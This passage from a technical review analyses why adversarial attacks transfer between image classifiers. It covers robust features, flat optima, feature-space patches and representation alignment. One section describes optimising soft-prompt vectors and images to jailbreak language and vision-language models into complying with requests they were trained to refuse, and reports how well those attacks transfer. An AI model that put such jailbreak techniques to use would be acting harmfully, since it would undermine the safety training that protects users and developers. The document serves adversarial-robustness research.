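An attack can only use what its source model responds to, so the choice of source may matter more than the choice of loss. One version of this idea relies on a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019 between robust and non-robust features. A feature, in this sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number. Let y be +1 for images of some class and −1 for all others. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the most harmful small change δ to every image:

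E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a small change can lower y · f(x) by up to 1. A feature with an average of 3 stays at 2 or above, so it is robust. A feature with an average of 0.5 can fall to −0.5, so it is non-robust, although it helps the network classify ordinary photographs.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that ordinary networks don't necessarily share many features. An attack on one network can succeed by changing a few fragile features that other networks lack. Light adversarial training makes the source model less dependent on such features, so the attacker has to change features that more networks respond to.

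They tested this with ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different sizes, ε. The attacks were faint, targeted perturbations optimised for 300 steps. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent. ViT is a standard vision transformer, and CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with written descriptions.

| Loss and source model | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
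|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ordinary ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, ε = 0.1 | 59.4 | 78.8 | 41.1 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy, ε = 1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit loss, ordinary ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 77.9 | 39.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit loss, ε = 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit loss, ε = 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

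Attacks using cross-entropy almost never reached the target class on ViT when they were made on an ordinary ResNet-50, but they succeeded 29.9% of the time when made on a slightly robust one. Changing the loss while keeping the ordinary ResNet-50 raised the rate only to 3.9%. So a boundary loss such as cross-entropy can transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer if the source model is suitable. GAP's success with adversarially trained source models in the 2024 comparison is consistent with this.

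With the logit loss, transfer to convolutional networks peaked at a source-network robustness of about ε = 0.1 and fell as robustness increased further. Springer and colleagues suggest that strongly robust networks don't use many of the features that ordinary networks depend on, so attacks on them leave those features unchanged.

They also tried a feature-space attack much like the Activation Attack. They altered 990 images so that their features in the source model's last layer before the head matched those of each of 10 target pictures. They then measured the cosine similarity between a second network's features for the altered image and for the target. With an ordinary source, the average was 0.33 on VGG-16 and 0.07 on ViT. At ε = 0.1 it rose to 0.53 and 0.20, and at ε = 5 it fell back to 0.33 and 0.09. The absolute values are hard to judge because their table has no figures for unaltered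 images, but the rise and fall are clear. Matching the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 did little to match those of ViT.

This account is an alternative to the claim about boundary losses more than to overfitting itself, because it implies that both kinds of attack can fit features peculiar to the source encoder. But it can't explain on its own why exact Wasserstein patches did ten times as well as GAP on Swin, since both attacks used the same source models.

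Attackers can improve transfer by stopping the source model's training early, but there is evidence against the usual explanation, that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained ResNet-50s on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust ones. Transfer from both networks peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and fell afterwards. If the explanation were right, transfer from the second network should have kept improving as it learned its non-robust features more fully. This finding doesn't contradict the results of Springer and colleagues, who changed the type of training and not its length.

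### Flat optima and averaging over weights

Gubri and colleagues think that the sharpness of the source model explains the benefit of early stopping. A network with weights w is sharp if a small change e to those weights can greatly increase its training loss L:

sharpness = max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) − L(w)

Transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped, when sharpness also fell. When Gubri and colleagues moved the drop to a different epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate no peak appeared. They then trained source models with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method shifts the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Attacks from these models transferred up to 28.8 percentage points better than attacks from early-stopped models. Adversarially trained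 networks also tend to be flatter than ordinary ones, so flatness may partly explain why slightly robust sources work.

Flatness could help if the source and target models have similar loss surfaces that are slightly shifted relative to each other. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) calls this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. The attack climbs to a peak of the source model's loss, and the corresponding peak in the target model is a short distance away. If both peaks are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of half the distance between them, the attacked image reaches only 14% of the maximum loss on the target model. If the peaks are flatter, with a standard deviation of twice that distance, it reaches 88%.

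The LGV method starts with a trained ResNet-50 and continues training it for 5 to 10 epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving the weights four times per epoch. At each step of the attack, it computes the gradient on a different saved network. The attacks were untargeted, made only small changes to the images, and used only images that every target model classified correctly. The figures are success rates in per cent.

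| Source | Another ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 29.6 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| The same, with random noise added to its weights | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| One network with the average of the saved weights | 84.9 | 63.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| A different saved network at each step (LGV) | 95.4 | 85.5 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

The result for the second ResNet-50 is strong evidence that attacks overfit to the source model's weights. This network has the same architecture as the source, yet fewer than half of the attacks made on a single network fooled it, while LGV attacks fooled it almost every time. Even adding random noise to the weights improved transfer, whereas adding it to the image gradients did not.

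The network with averaged weights was much flatter than the original, as the misalignment hypothesis requires. But the individual saved networks were also flatter than the original, and attacks transferred less well when made using one of them alone. Variety among the source's weights therefore seems to help in addition to flatness.

This evidence doesn't show that boundary losses in particular cause poor transfer. LGV uses class scores and improves transfer without a feature-space loss. Its saved networks differ in both encoder and head, so we can't tell from the improvement which part the original attack had fitted too closely. A Wasserstein patch might also transfer better if it were optimized against a set of saved networks, since its gradient passes through one particular encoder.

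Sharpness may matter less when the source and target models have very different designs. All the target models in the LGV experiments were convolutional, and success on Inception-v3 remained low. In *Going Further*, transfer to most ImageNet networks declined late in the source model's training, but transfer to the two vision transformers stayed level.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

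A better test would keep the data and white-box success equal and vary the head and encoder separately, perhaps with Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Small as source models. The feature-space patch would match the features of real images of the target class, and the boundary patch would match the source model's class probabilities for the same images. Both would use the exact Wasserstein distance, so the two losses would differ only in whether they compare features or class probabilities. Comparing these patches with ordinary GAP and logit patches would show how much the real images had helped.

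The researchers would save each patch at intervals during training and compare patches with the same white-box success, say 70%, on new images. If no boundary patch reached that level on ConvNeXt-Small, weak optimisation would be enough to explain the boundary patches' failure there.

They would then test the patches on several new heads attached to the original encoder, and on a new encoder attached to the original head. The second test is harder because a new encoder's features have different coordinates. They could train another Swin-Tiny from different starting weights, use clean images to fit a linear map from its features to the original encoder's, and put the original head after the map. The test would be fair only if this combination classified clean images nearly as well as the original model. Finally, they would test the same patches on other architecture families.

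| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the head | Boundary patches lose far more than feature-space patches with a new head, and training them against many heads greatly improves transfer to other families |
| Overfitting to the encoder | Both kinds of patch keep most of their success with a new head and lose most of it with a new encoder |
| Weak optimisation | The gap in transfer disappears between patches with equal white-box success |
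| Unequal data | The gap disappears when the boundary patch uses the same pictures |
| Fragile features in the source model | Both kinds transfer much better from a slightly robust version of the same source |
| Sharpness and lack of variety | Both kinds transfer much better when each step uses a different nearby set of weights |

Several of these explanations could be partly right, so the size of each change would matter more than whether it occurred. Much of the experiment would take little compute, because patches and linear heads are quick to train. Training the second Swin-Tiny and the slightly robust source models would take the most.

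## When do attacks on internal representations fail to transfer?

A feature-space attack depends on the source model's encoder, the layer the attacker chose and, in some methods, a single target image, even though it doesn't use the model's head. Any of these can overfit the attack to the source model or keep it from working at all.

### The target picture

The 60-pixel "Australian terrier" patches from Labarbarie and colleagues show how much the L2 attack depends on its target picture. The table gives the patches' targeted success rates (%) by target family and the mean across all seven families.

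| Source and patch | Older convolutional | DeiT | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2, first point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, L2, second point | 36.64 | 3.59 | 0.50 | 8.12 |
| ResNet-50, L2, third point | 43.83 | 4.98 | 0.58 | 9.89 |
| ResNet-50, exact Wasserstein | 43.34 | 6.46 | 0.63 | 9.94 |
| Swin-Tiny, L2, first point | 4.12 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 1.72 |
| Swin-Tiny, L2, second point | 26.97 | 7.20 | 6.13 | 8.30 |
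| Swin-Tiny, L2, third point | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Swin-Tiny, exact Wasserstein | 50.77 | 13.64 | 8.19 | 16.05 |

The patch for the third point on Swin-Tiny failed as completely on the other Swins as it did everywhere else. Failed optimisation seems a more likely cause than overfitting to Swin-Tiny, because the L2 loss became noisy during training on that network.

The first point on ResNet-50 failed even though its loss converged, which is less strange than it sounds. If x̄ is the average feature vector of the attacked images, the L2 loss splits into two parts:

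(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖² = ‖x̄ − y‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The first part is the distance from the average attacked image to the target point, and the second is how much the attacked images differ from one another. A patch can reduce the second part by outweighing the rest of each scene, without bringing any scene closer to a terrier. This lowers the Wasserstein loss less, because that loss also increases when the attacked images are more alike than real terriers are. Labarbarie and colleagues don't report the two parts separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

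With the two successful points on ResNet-50, the success rate fell from about 40% on the older convolutional networks to about 0.5% on Swin, a drop similar to that in the main comparison. The Wasserstein patch did no better on Swin.

Whether a patch works best on its own model family also seems to vary with the class or the patch size. The Wasserstein patch from Swin-Tiny was six times as successful on the older convolutional networks as on the other Swins. But in the main comparison, which used nine other classes and larger patches, Swin patches did best on Swin models.

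### The depth of the layer

Labarbarie and colleagues computed the loss at the encoder's last layer and also at the ends of the second and third of Swin's four main blocks. With the sliced Wasserstein distance, mean transfer was 21.64% at the last layer, 12.45% at the end of the third block and 0.2% at the end of the second, which is barely above the rate without a patch. The next table shows the percentages separately for the other Swins and for the remaining five ordinary families, whose averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

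| Layers in the loss | Exact, Swin | Exact, other five | Sliced, Swin | Sliced, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second block | not reported | not reported | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third block | 38.4 | 13.1 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Last layer | 49.1 | 15.6 | 44.1 | 17.1 |
| Third block and last layer | 48.4 | 18.5 | 34.5 | 16.7 |
| All three | 24.8 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 10.7 |

Moving the loss back from the last layer to the third block reduced transfer to the other Swins more than to the other families, both proportionally and in percentage points. The last layer's features may therefore be somewhat more specific to Swin. Using both layers with the exact distance improved transfer to all five other families but not to the Swins. Labarbarie and colleagues think the extra layer helps the optimiser find a better solution. That alone would not explain why transfer improved only outside the Swin family, though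 the sliced version of the distance showed no such gain.

For small perturbations, Inkawhich and colleagues found that their Feature Distribution Attack transferred best from a somewhat earlier layer: the twelfth of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks, the end of the third of DenseNet-121's four dense blocks, and the fourteenth of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers. Each source network's best layer was the same for every network they attacked, so an attacker could find it by testing on any second network. With DenseNet-121 as the source and all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible targets, the attack made VGG19 predict the chosen class on 29.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.9%, compared with 1.4% and 2.2% for a standard attack on the class scores.

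Attacks at early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the chosen class, because later layers amplified the disturbance without directing it towards any particular class. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the middle layers learn the concepts needed for the task, and that the layers after them adapt these concepts to the particular model. They compared their auxiliary classifiers at each layer with the source model's final output, and found that agreement rose sharply just after the layer where attacks transferred best. Some rise is inevitable in any network as layers get closer to the output, so the evidence for their explanation is where the sharp rise began.

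Results from the Intermediate Level Attack show more directly that placing the loss at a late layer can reduce transfer. Huang and colleagues made untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, testing layers 0 to 6. With a momentum attack as the guide, moving the loss from layer 4 to layer 6 strengthened the attack on the source model, reducing its accuracy from 11.3% to 2.3%. However, layer 4 worked best against all three other networks. The loss was the same at both layers and used no class scores, so the attack overfitted to the source through hidden features.

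Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. At later layers, the direction they borrow from an ordinary attack and the flat approximation to the decision boundary that their loss implies both become better guides. But very close to the output, the source model's boundary becomes flatter than the boundary a majority vote of many networks would have. To test this, they inserted three extra linear layers near the end of ResNet-18, with and without nonlinear functions between them. Transfer declined less towards the output with the nonlinear functions, as expected from their explanation.

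These results differ from the Swin experiment's at the last layer but match them at early layers for targeted attacks. The most likely reason for the difference is that the losses vary in which features they can pick out. The Wasserstein loss compares position-averaged features by plain distance, which counts every feature equally. At an early layer, these averages probably describe little more than colour and texture, so matching the averages for bird houses doesn't make a scene look like a bird house. At the last layer, the encoder has already separated the classes, so plain distance is enough. The auxiliary networks of Inkawhich and colleagues can find the few features that matter at a middle layer. Huang and colleagues need no information about a target class because their attack is untargeted.

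The source models differ too, since both studies of faint perturbations used convolutional networks and the ablation used only Swin. Testing the Wasserstein patch at several depths of a ResNet-50 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the architecture.

### Perturbations added inside the network

An attacker can also add a vector directly to a hidden layer and let the remaining layers process the result, instead of changing the picture as in the image attacks described so far. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call this a "representation-space attack". They hypothesize that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' representations line up geometrically.

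One study trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. It then used 20 images of one class to optimise a single perturbation that would make the networks predict another class. The perturbation was added either to the pixels or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and was optimised on one, three, five or seven networks. The pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on new networks as on their source networks. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on their source networks but hardly at all on new ones, with occasional partial success at layer 1, where the networks' features may not yet have diverged much. Neither larger perturbations nor more source networks improved transfer.

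The paper shows these results only as plots, and the pixel attack was easy because it was allowed large changes. The smallest limit on the change to each pixel value was 0.25, four times the usual limit for a faint perturbation if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. It is still striking that the attack on internal representations failed to transfer, because the ten networks had the same architecture and training data.

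The paper's theory explains this failure to transfer with two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates. The first has features φ(x) and weights w. The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Both give every image the score w · φ(x), so any change to the image affects both scores equally. But adding the same vector δ to each network's hidden layer changes the first score by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

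Suppose that Q is a random rotation and that δ points along w, the most effective direction on the first network. The second network then receives a fraction R of the effect, where R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It is negative half the time, its average is zero, and with H features

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With 512 features, the average size of R is about 0.035. The chance that the second network receives even a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is below one in 13,000.

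### Why feature-space patches can still transfer

This theory is compatible with the Wasserstein patch. The patch changes pixels and uses the hidden features only to measure the result, so Gupta and colleagues would count it as an attack on the input.

Suppose one network stores "fur" as its first feature and "wings" as its second, while another stores them in the opposite order. In both networks, a higher "wings" value raises the score for "bird". Adding 1 to the second feature raises the first network's "bird" score, but in the second network it increases "fur" instead. A patch that looks like a wing increases "wings" in both networks, even if the attacker looked only at the first network's features while making it.

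The same holds for any Q. If a patch shifts the first network's features by Δ, it shifts the second's by Q⁻¹Δ, and the second score changes by

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹Δ) = w · Δ

which is exactly the change in the first. A patch that matches a target picture's features in one network also matches them in the other.

Transfer is perfect in this theory because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function on every possible image. Real classifiers agree on most photographs but often disagree on attacked ones, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. A direction in the source model's features transfers to the target model only if the pixel changes that move the source's features along it also move the target's features along a corresponding direction.

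Tramèr and colleagues built an extreme case in which attacks fail to transfer, using images of the digits 3 and 7. They changed two central pixels to have the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model ignores them, but a quadratic model can multiply them and classify every image correctly. Before this change, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, an ordinary perturbation fooled the linear model, but fooling the quadratic model required changing the signs of the central pixels. Neither attack worked on the other model, even though both changed the input.

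### Language and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They used jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. They optimised 80 vectors, rather than words, and placed them in front of the request's word vectors. They divided eight models into three groups by vector length, and attacks optimised on one model almost never worked on another in the same group. The optimisation was unstable even on the models the attacks were optimised on, which limits the conclusion.

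Attacks made with the same method transferred well among 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama model, saved during fine-tuning on three datasets. Many worked as well on another version as on the source. Fine-tuning had left the internal coordinates nearly unchanged. The average cosine similarity between two versions' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

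Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, are harder to fit into the hypothesis. Two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, found that image jailbreaks hardly transfer between such models, although they change the input pixels rather than an internal representation. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image in these models is more like a hidden representation, because an image encoder and a small network called a projector turn it into vectors before the language model receives it. Text jailbreaks made on two models did transfer to others, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

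They then optimised noise on the projector's output vectors, using only the language model that follows, and these attacks transferred. The paper's abstract attributes this to alignment of the models' representations at that point. But in the paper's measurements, no pair of models had similar image representations there, and similarity appeared only in the final layer of models that shared a language model. Transfer seems to depend on whether the layers after the perturbation respond to it in the same way across models, which is the condition w · Qδ expresses in the theory.

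Treating images as internal also weakens the hypothesis as a rule about where the attacker makes the change, because every image classifier turns pixels into hidden vectors. Nobody knows in advance which part of a model will count as the input. Asking whether two models respond alike to the same change avoids this problem.

### Measuring whether two models correspond

Researchers often compare representations by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take a set of inputs, and let K contain the dot product of one model's feature vectors for every pair of inputs. Let L contain the same for the other model. Gupta and colleagues give the formula

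CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional, meaning that both models find the same inputs similar. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare convolutional networks for this kind of reason.

Rotating a model's features leaves their dot products unchanged, so CKA is 1 for two networks that differ by a rotation, even though a perturbation added inside one would almost certainly fail in the other. CKA was also a poor guide to transfer between the language models. It was above 0.99 between fine-tuned versions, but it reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models too, and attacks between those pairs failed. These scores may also be inflated, because the printed formula omits centring. Unless Gupta and colleagues subtracted the mean beforehand,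 a large component common to all inputs would push the score towards 1.

CKA's invariance to rotation is an advantage for patches, since a patch doesn't need the two models to share coordinates. But CKA computed on clean photographs measures how well the models agree on those photographs, and a patch can push features far from the ones they produce. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) distinguishes representational similarity, which CKA measures, from functional similarity, which concerns what the networks do as a whole. A transfer attack needs functional similarity on attacked images, and representational similarity is useful only to the extent that it predicts this.

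For a more direct measurement, Inkawhich and colleagues trained auxiliary classifiers on the target networks as well, and measured how much each attack raised the probability of the chosen class at each layer. Attacks from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 raised it by up to about 80 percentage points at some layer of the target, while attacks from VGG19 raised it by at most about 40. With the best layers, the average targeted success rate was 34% for attacks from DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for VGG19. Changes in VGG19's features evidently produced weaker changes in the other networks' features, perhaps because VGG19 separated the classes less clearly.

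Tramèr and colleagues tested the link in a simpler setting. They shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the two class averages in pixel space, and checked how well each model's feature map preserved that direction. A linear model, a quadratic model and a fully connected network preserved it closely enough to meet their theoretical condition, and the shift reduced these models' accuracy to between 39% and 51%. A convolutional network preserved it less well, and its accuracy fell only to 76%. Four models and one pair of digits are not much evidence, but the result fits the expected pattern.

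*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions where classifiers are sensitive to attack. Similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern, and among the adversarially trained classifiers a standard attack did about as well as one designed to transfer. GAP's success with adversarially trained sources in the 2024 comparison fits this result.

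*Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests which features robust networks might share. When classifying a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Such examples are only illustrations, but they are consistent with the paper's report that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained source models.

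These measurements are all correlations, and similar networks may share training data or methods that improve transfer for other reasons. A researcher could test whether similarity causes transfer by deliberately making two models less similar. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defence for language models that does this by training a small adapter to lower the CKA between the protected model's hidden states and those of a fixed second model on harmful requests. Such an experiment would also need to check that the adapted model is no harder to attack directly, because an adapter that makes the model more robust would reduce transfer too.
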